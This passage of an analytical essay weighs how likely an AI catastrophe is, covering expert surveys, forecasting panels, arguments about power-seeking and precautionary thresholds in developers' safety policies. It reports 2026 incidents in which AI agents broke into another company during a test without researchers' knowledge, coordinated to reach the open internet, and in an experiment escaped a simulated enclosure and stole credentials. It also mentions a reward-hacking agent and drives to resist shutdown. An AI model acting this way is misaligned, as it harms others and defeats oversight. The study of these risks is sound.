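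Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the risk in the first example would be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Arguments that predict doom

Ord and colleagues note that the formula works the same way for very high estimates. A reader might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent before hearing any argument. The table shows her final estimate after she hears an argument that the risk is one in a billion, or instead an argument that it is 95 per cent.

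| Chance that the argument is sound | After an argument for one in a billion | After an argument for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% | 94% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 48% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 1.9% |

A 1 per cent doubt multiplies the reassuring figure by 100,000 and barely changes the alarming one. Anyone who claims that the risk from AI is negligible therefore needs an extremely reliable argument, or several independent ones. Those who think doom is nearly certain also need a reliable argument, because theirs usually has many steps. If it has six steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the argument has a 26 per cent chance of being sound, and the reader's final estimate is about 26 per cent instead of 95.

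That is much lower, but it is still a large risk. An argument for doom can therefore justify precautions even if it is probably wrong. This does not help the mugger, because a story with perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of being true would leave her figure practically unchanged. An argument for doom also needs to be checked against the other side, as in Hansson's procedure, and it fails if there are equally good arguments there.

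In the bottom row, the reassuring argument barely changes her starting figure, which the formula cannot supply. The argument for doom nearly doubles that figure, and it makes a much bigger difference to someone who starts lower. A reader who started at 1 in 10,000 and gave the argument a 1 per cent chance of being sound would end at about 1 per cent. Starting at one in a billion would give almost the same result. To get well below 1 per cent, she would have to find the argument less credible, and for that she needs to examine its steps.

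## How likely an AI catastrophe is on present evidence

Most published figures for an AI catastrophe come from surveys and forecasting panels, where people can state a probability without explaining how they reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such figures should not guide policy, but the figures are the best record of what informed people believe. Each figure is hard to interpret unless it specifies an outcome and a period. A disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity is more likely than one that kills everyone, and either is much more likely to happen within a century than within a single year.

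### What AI researchers answer

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It asked about half of them how probable it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

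The fourth edition came out in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. The median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When AI Impacts combined three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave them at least 25 per cent. The doubling of the median may overstate the change, since people tend to answer in round numbers and the mean rose by only about 2 points.

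These figures could be wrong in either direction. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and only 10 per cent replied. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, which would make the figures too high. But the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues, and some of those researchers are very worried. The answers also predate the developments of 2025 and 2026.

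Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the way the 2023 edition asked about extinction encourages apocalyptic answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to a different complaint, that only a handful of people answered these questions. Nearly all respondents received a question that mentioned extinction, and each saw a randomly assigned wording. Random assignment makes the answers to each wording representative of the whole sample, but it doesn't correct the bias if every wording suggests that extinction is a serious possibility.

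Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. A researcher could still give a disaster a 5 per cent chance but worry more about a harm that is already happening. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83 per cent of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

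Survey estimates of AI risk depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. These people had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried about AI than the general public.

### Forecasters and their record

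AI researchers know the technology, but most have little practice in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought experts together with superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests. After the participants had exchanged arguments for months, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4 per cent. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes that the tournament's estimates, especially the superforecasters', are much lower than those of most researchers in the field.

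We can now check some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts, and both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, whereas the median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have also revised their forecasts, each time to an earlier date. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 by the end of 2024. Neither date has arrived, so we can't yet tell whether these forecasts were wrong.

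A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating its danger. A superforecaster could have been ten years out about the Olympiad and still be right that humanity will survive. Forecasters do, however, connect the speed of AI progress with its danger. The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, and Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

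They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 in the slow scenario and a 10 per cent chance in the rapid one. If someone thinks the rapid scenario has a 25 per cent chance and, for simplicity, ignores everything between the two, her overall figure is

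0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress, so she might reasonably give the rapid scenario more weight than they would. If she gave it 50 per cent, her figure would be 6 per cent.

The panel's question covers a catastrophe that killed a billion people even if humanity survived, but unlike the AI Impacts question, it excludes a permanent loss of human control in which nobody died. Smaller harms are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent if nobody adds further safeguards. "Catastrophic" there meant over a million deaths or over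 $100 billion in losses, so the figure is not a forecast of extinction.

People in these debates often cite Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. Growiec and Prettner report that, as of April 2026, its median forecast for the arrival of an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people was 2032. This forecast does not measure how dangerous such an AI would be.

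### The chance this century and the chance this year

The same belief can sound frightening or trivial depending on whether it is stated as a risk per century or per year, since the two figures can differ by a factor of a hundred. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) converts one to the other with a hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has occurred before. Adding the monthly hazards gives a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 in a year, which gives a probability of about 11 per cent.

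The table applies this to the expert panel's answers. Each yearly figure is an average over the period since the previous date, with the first period starting in mid-2026. The yearly figures are rough because each total is the median answer to a separate question.

| | Slow progress: total risk | Slow progress: risk per year | Rapid progress: total risk | Rapid progress: risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
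| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.2% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 0.02% | 10% | 0.1% |

Some people inside the AI companies give much higher figures for the near future. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies whether AI systems keep to human intentions, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That is a little over 1 per cent a year, about five times the panel's rate under rapid progress, and his estimate is for a worse outcome. If the same risk continued until 2100, the total risk would be about 54 per cent.

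But we have no reason to think the risk is the same every year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats part of it as the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and that part depends on how far capabilities advance, not how long the advance takes. A low yearly figure is therefore not reassuring by itself. If developers took twenty years over a step that would otherwise take two, and did not use the extra time to make it safer, the yearly risk from that step would fall to a tenth but the total would stay the same.

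### Where the experts disagree

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known individuals' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. They run from under 0.01 per cent, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is at 10 to 25 per cent, and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, is at 20 per cent. Part of the spread arises because the estimates answer different questions. The list gives 46 per cent for the safety researcher Paul Christiano, but he guessed that there was a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI.

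Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. Field surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its users can control, while those in the other saw it as an agent that may escape control. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

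| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

(I.e. "human-level" here stands for Field's stricter definition, an AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.)

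The groups differ widely on how soon advanced systems will arrive and whether people could switch them off, but hardly at all on whether such systems will try to preserve themselves. Safety researchers made up only 9 per cent of the sample, so their averages come from very few people, but the gap on whether people could switch systems off is too large to dismiss.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of, or had only heard of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek things like resources and its own survival. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may seek the arguments out while sceptics remain unfamiliar with them because they are sceptical. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.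 Even so, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought others overstated them.

### The steps from capable machines to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) takes the leading version of the argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divides it into six claims about the period up to 2070. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each is the probability that a claim is true if the earlier claims are true.

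| Claim | Worried reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 90% | 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 50% | 20% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 50% | 10% |
| This grows into the complete disempowerment of humanity | 30% | 30% |
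| That is an existential catastrophe | 90% | 90% |
| **All six** | **5.5%** | **0.4%** |

The two readers disagree on only two claims, but the worried reader's final estimate is more than ten times the sceptic's. To get as low as one in a million, the sceptic would have to give the third, fourth and fifth claims a probability of about 1 per cent each.

The first claim is now much easier to believe. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best AI systems in 2023 could complete only research tasks that take a person seconds, while today's best can complete some that take experts hours or days. Tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. These systems still have many weaknesses, and the trend could stop. But an expert who told Field that such machines were too far away to worry about has less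 reason to say so now. There is also little doubt about the incentives, given what companies are already spending.

The dispute is mainly about the middle of the table. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning. People cannot specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist being switched off or given a different goal, because either would stop it from achieving the one it had. If it were also far more intelligent than people, they could not regain control.

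Thorstad thinks that this reasoning conflates three claims. The weakest, which he accepts, is that power would help agents achieve many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power. This does not follow, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many AI agents would pursue power to such a degree that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

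Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, with goals that differ from what people want. Developers have already seen this. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head, so that it could see none, and stopped watering. But misalignment can be harmless, as in a system that overvalues green tea. Thorstad argues that the known examples fall far short of the degree of misalignment needed for a catastrophe, and that many involve very simple systems. Language models understand moral reasons and can use them to interpret a badly worded instruction. He told GPT-4o to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research. It refused and explained why.

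Some theorists have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. In the best-known model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, most possible goals in a certain sense favour keeping options open. Thorstad concludes that such theorems also fail to establish the strong claim. Wanting to keep options open is certainly very different from wanting to rule the world.

His distinction is right, and it should lower the estimates of anyone who moved directly from "power is useful" to "AI will seize power". But he shows only that the leading arguments do not establish the conclusion, not that it is false. The test with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because a model that describes a plan as wrong in conversation might still follow it during a long task. Growiec and Prettner would add that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so a system might understand human values perfectly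 without being guided by them.

They also describe how people could lose control even if no AI seeks it. Firms and armies that let AI make decisions faster and more cheaply will outcompete those that insist on human judgement, so people may hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back. Misuse could also cause a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of a small group that uses AI to design a pathogen. Thorstad's objection does not apply to either route, so a complete estimate must be somewhat higher than the figures in the sceptic's column.

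Some popular objections don't concern how likely a catastrophe is. The most familiar is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as bias and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that this talk caused the surge of investment in AI, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. Even if the objection were correct, it would be a reason to discuss the danger less, but the danger could be just as great.

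### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. According to Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*, other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. The *L.A. Times* reports that 700 agents did this, and that they were trying to solve a problem. Anthropic had seen related behaviour in controlled experiments, in which one model broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to complete its task.

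These incidents count against one part of Thorstad's case. Agents much more capable than GPT-4o pursued an assigned goal by unauthorised means that harmed another company, which is closer to robbing a bank than to hoping for a salary. Any understanding they had of right and wrong did not stop them. The incidents also show that the people in charge may not notice such behaviour at the time, and that many copies of a system can act together.

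These incidents do not show that AI will cause human extinction. The agents were trying to succeed at a task, and nothing suggests that they sought lasting power over anyone. People discovered what had happened and made it public. We would expect a break-in of this kind if AI systems are heading towards catastrophic power-seeking, but also if they are merely careless about rules and developers will learn to restrain them. Suppose a reader put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent and thinks such incidents are twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Her odds rise from 2 : 98 to 4 : 98, or about 3.9 per cent. A sceptic who started at one in a million would end at about two in a million.

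Developers' statements about their own products fit this reading. Hubinger rates the risk from today's models as low. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that his 10 per cent estimate is a personal view about future systems and that Anthropic has not adopted it. He also says that researchers do not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned. OpenAI maintains that its latest model, Astra, is safer than earlier ones, although an analyst quoted by Bloomberg thinks it may also be less transparent. A company has a commercial interest in calling its current model safe, and perhaps also in making its future ones sound powerful. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano, who has worked on these problems for years, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in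 the very near term".

### The range that the evidence supports

None of this evidence supports a minute probability. Even the superforecasters, the most sceptical of the groups, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 250, and they did so before seeing how fast AI would improve. To defend a figure of one in a million, someone would have to be almost certain that several separate steps toward catastrophe won't happen, and the incidents have made that harder for at least one of them. Near-certainty of catastrophe is no easier to defend, because every step would have to be very probable, and nobody has shown that AI systems will seek the kind of power that would end human control, or that people would be unable to stop them.

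A probability of about 1 to 10 per cent this century best fits the surveys, the expert panel and the arguments. This covers existential catastrophe in the broad sense, including a permanent loss of control, and the figure for extinction alone should be lower. Spread evenly to 2100, this is 0.01 to 0.14 per cent a year, though much of the risk may fall in the few years when AI first surpasses people. A reader convinced by Thorstad can reasonably estimate a few tenths of a per cent, while one who expects very rapid progress and doubts that anyone could switch off a superintelligent system can reasonably estimate 20 per cent or more.

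Informed people disagree widely about the risk. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a poll in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at the same university put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group declined to give a number because they thought too little was known.

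## Acting on a hypothesis one does not believe

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5 per cent thinks it probably won't happen. If she still wants governments and companies to prepare for one, she is asking them to act on a claim she doesn't believe herself. A critic can complain about this, but people do the same when they fasten a seat belt, since they don't expect to crash. A claim can be worth acting on at a lower probability than belief requires, and how much lower depends on what is at stake.

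### Belief, credence and acceptance

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true. To accept a claim, in his sense, is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. A defence lawyer who privately feels sure that her client is guilty can't choose to feel otherwise, but she can still accept that he is innocent and reason from that premise throughout the trial.

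The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the same year that what a person accepts can reasonably vary from one context to another, although her beliefs should not. In his example, a man owns a chair and a tall ladder. He thinks each is very likely to be sound and would bet on either at the same odds. Yet he takes the chair's soundness for granted when he sits on it but not the ladder's when he is about to climb it, because a fall from the ladder could kill him.

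A working hypothesis is a claim that someone accepts for a stated purpose and a limited time while testing it. Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with a fever and a stiff neck. The doctor thinks a virus is the most likely cause, but she starts antibiotics at once in case it is bacterial meningitis, which can kill within hours. Her purpose is to choose tonight's treatment, her test is an analysis of the spinal fluid, and her time limit is the day or two the laboratory needs to complete it. If the result is negative, she stops the antibiotics. She needs the test to know when to stop, and the time limit so that the treatment does not continue just because nobody cancelled it.

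Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains that people need such simplifications because nobody can keep every uncertainty in mind. We therefore treat many probable claims as certain for the time being. An engineer designing a product questions a few parts at a time and assumes that the rest will work. We also have to be able to treat these claims as uncertain again. Hansson imagines that he has opened and carefully checked a revolver and says he knows it is unloaded. Someone then points it at his head and asks whether he may pull the trigger. Hansson says no, and he thinks it is reasonable to return to probabilities at that point, because the stakes have changed although the evidence has not.

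Pascal needed more than acceptance, because for him acting like a believer was only a step towards belief. He admits that acting this way "will deaden your acuteness", in the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia suggests that a follower of Pascal might say God would reward even a sincere attempt that failed. A precaution against a technology needs neither belief nor a sincere attempt at it, so the objection that people can't believe at will does not apply. A vaccine works equally well if the minister who paid for it thought the epidemic would never come. Disbelief can still do some harm, because people who think a safety drill is pointless may perform it carelessly.

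### Clifford's shipowner and James's reply

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford published the best-known attack on believing without evidence, "The Ethics of Belief", in 1877. In his example, a shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and he worries that he ought to pay for an expensive overhaul. He talks himself out of his doubts by remembering how many voyages the ship has survived. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths, even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, and concludes that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

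That conclusion applies to people who believe on poor evidence that AI will destroy humanity, and equally to a developer who is convinced, without having looked very hard, that its product is harmless. Clifford also doesn't require evidence of danger before anyone acts. He considers a shipowner who is certain that his ship is sound but has it examined anyway because so many lives depend on it. Clifford approves, though he still thinks the belief matters, since a man who has already made up his mind will not investigate fairly. Later in the essay he writes that in many cases "it is our duty to act upon probabilities" when the evidence is too weak for belief, partly because acting on a probability and watching what happens is how people get better evidence.

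The philosopher William James answered Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He argued that people may follow their hopes and inclinations when they face what he called a genuine option and the evidence cannot settle it. An option is genuine if it is living (the person can take both sides seriously), forced (she cannot avoid choosing) and momentous (the stakes are high, or the chance will not come again). He pointed out that someone who waits for proof has also made a choice. She has judged that being wrong would be worse than missing the truth, and that judgment does not come from the evidence.

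Haller draws a parallel between James's argument and the case for precaution. A forecast of catastrophe that competent scientists take seriously is a living option. It is forced, because people who wait for a better model carry on with the activity in the meantime, and it is momentous, because nobody can undo a catastrophe. But James's argument can be used to justify either choice, so someone moved more by the benefits of AI than by its dangers could use it to defend pressing ahead. To favour precaution, Haller also needs Pascal's comparison of what we would lose by each mistake.

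James defended a right to believe, which is more than an advocate of precaution needs. He thought that forbidding people to believe a claim also forbids them to act as if it were true. If Cohen and Bratman are right, people can act on a claim without believing it, so a person can satisfy Clifford by not believing in the catastrophe and still do everything that Haller recommends. James also defended the right to believe only for questions that evidence cannot settle. People can investigate what an AI system is able to do, so acting ahead of the evidence on that question is reasonable only while they are looking for it.

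### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot leave it to other people to weigh the consequences of mistakes. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He wrote that we would want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison, but much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

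Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should say how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician needs to be surer of this before injecting a child than a vet does before injecting a monkey, so no single verdict from the laboratory would suit both, but both can use the same probability. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who states a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a claim about it.

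Jeffrey's proposal is attractive for AI because a company's testers could report a probability and its managers, or a regulator, could decide how much danger to tolerate. But the testers have to make some of Rudner's decisions before they can report a probability, such as which dangerous abilities to look for and how many weeks to spend trying to draw one out before concluding that the system lacks it. Hansson adds that a mind with unlimited capacity could keep a probability for everything, but human scientists have to take some theory for granted even to make a measurement.

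Hansson's own solution is to have two standards of proof. Scientists should admit a claim to the textbooks only when its supporters have proved it, because other researchers will build on it. But a government may restrict a chemical when there is relevant evidence that it is dangerous, even if that evidence is not yet enough for the textbooks. Scientists should judge the evidence just as carefully in both cases and change only how much of it they require. Hansson thinks this can only go so far, because a claim about toxicity depends on claims about biology and biochemistry that scientists accepted under the ordinary standard, and nobody could reassess them all.

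Separate standards for belief and action help answer a common complaint about arguments on AI risk. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that once extinction appears in a calculation, almost any sacrifice seems tolerable, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. That is right, and it is a good reason not to believe a catastrophe is coming merely because it would be terrible. But the more severe a catastrophe would be, the lower the probability at which people should act on it.

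### The threshold for acting

The required probability follows from the losses caused by the two possible mistakes. A false alarm is taking a precaution against a threat that is not real, and a miss is failing to take a precaution against a real threat. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss, each compared with having made the right choice.

| | The threat is real (probability *p*) | The threat is not real (probability 1 − *p*) |
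|---|---|---|
| Act as if it is real | 0 | *F* |
| Act as if it is not | *M* | 0 |

Acting as if the threat is real has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Acting as if it is not has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The first is smaller when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If we add *p* × *F* to both sides and divide by *F* + *M*, we get

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a real threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it is rational to act when the probability of the threat is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. A person can therefore be 98 per cent sure that the threat is not real and still have good reason to treat it as real.

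| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Probability above which to act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

This is the break-even rule in another form. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would certainly prevent a loss of *L*. A false alarm then wastes *C*, and a miss means a net loss of *L* − *C*, because skipping the precaution saved *C*. The threshold is therefore *C* / *L*, so the rule is to act when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*. If *C* is 1 and *L* is 100, the threshold is again 1 per cent. If the precaution would work only half the time, the net loss from a miss is 50 − 1 = 49, and the threshold rises to 2 per cent.

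The formula also accounts for Bratman's ladder. Suppose checking either the chair or the ladder takes a minute, a fall from the chair is as bad as losing 20 minutes, and a fall from the ladder is as bad as losing 10,000. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 0.01 per cent for the ladder, or just under 5 per cent for the chair. If he thinks each has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, he should check only the ladder.

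The formula is easy to apply to the wrong probability. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. Its example is a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that "we can't be confident humanity would survive". The chance of extinction is lower than 1 per cent, because humanity might survive the technology. If the technology had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction would be 0.1 per cent. That may well justify research, which costs little if the danger is imaginary, but not a ban, for which *F* is far larger. One reader replied that current language models lack abilities any human-level AI would need, such as learning and planning together, so there is little evidence that such a technology is near. Even if the evidence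 is weak, the probability of developing the technology within a decade could still be 1 per cent or more.

### What developers do when they are not sure

AI companies now make decisions of this kind when they release a system. Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds (descriptions of dangerous abilities) and requires stronger safeguards for any model that has reached one. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company must also apply those safeguards if it has not yet determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. This makes unnecessary safeguards more likely but reduces the chance of releasing a dangerous model without adequate protection.

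The first such case was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some of the outside experts who tried to misuse it reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested. Anthropic therefore introduced its "Level 3" safeguards as a precaution. These include programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and stricter controls against theft of the model. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the ordinary Level 2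 safeguards.

OpenAI has made similar decisions under its own policy, which has two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical".

| Date | System | What the company could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Significant help with weapons of mass destruction for people with basic scientific training |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm |
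| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | A High level of ability in cyberattacks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | A Critical level of ability in cyberattacks |

In the second and third cases, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached the High level but would treat it as if it had. In the fourth, Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. In less than a month, the company had provisionally accepted a claim, tested it and come to believe it. OpenAI made this assessment itself, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that forces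 it to restrict its product.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is as weak a standard as the catastrophe principle, because nobody can completely rule out anything. In practice the companies use the phrase only after a test has shown something, and Anthropic did not use it for Sonnet 4. The standard would still be clearer if they published the probability above which they act. An invented example shows how they might calculate one. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million if they prove unnecessary. If the model does have the dangerous ability, releasing it without them would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an attack that does $10 trillion of damage. That is an expected loss of $10 billion, so a miss costs $9.9 billion more than the right choice, and the threshold is

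0.1 / (0.1 + 9.9) = 1%

The company should therefore use the safeguards if it puts the probability of the dangerous ability above 1 per cent. It can lower this threshold by making false alarms less burdensome. Anthropic expected its filters to block some legitimate requests and to require moderately more computing, so it confined them to a narrow range of subjects and offered exemptions to organisations it had checked.

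A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about the difference between a model that has reached Level 3 and one that the company only treats as if it has. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but the company's beliefs and future options differ. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model, and said it might return to Level 2 if tests showed the stronger safeguards were unnecessary. Anthropic therefore had a purpose and a test for the precaution, but set no deadline for settling the question.

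Acting as if a claim were true also does not persuade others that it is. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that its thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it had expected, and that the science of testing models is too immature to give definite answers. The company could still take precautions on its own, but "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action by the whole industry. Part of the difficulty is that competitors have different amounts to lose from overlooking a real threat. A company with a good reputation may lose more than one without, and so may take precautions when the other would not, given the same evidence.

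### A trial with novices

The biological ratings rest on the hypothesis that an AI system could help a beginner do dangerous laboratory work. For a long time the only evidence came from written questions, which models answer very well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of the time. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

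| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row was the main measure, and it shows no benefit from AI. The figures represent 4 people in one group and 5 in the other. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish.

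This trial is the best evidence so far about how AI affects beginners, and it counts against the more alarming predictions. It also shows that a model's ability to answer questions about biology is a poor guide to how well it can help someone in a laboratory. But it does not rule out that the models gave dangerous help. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the completion rate, to about 13 per cent, a trial of this size would probably have found no significant difference. Hansson gives a similar example of a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Nobody could distinguish the five extra cases from chance, but Hansson holds that an effect can matter even if it is too small to detect.

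The trial also tested beginners working for a few weeks, not trained biologists or people with a year to work. It used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of the models released in 2026 has appeared.

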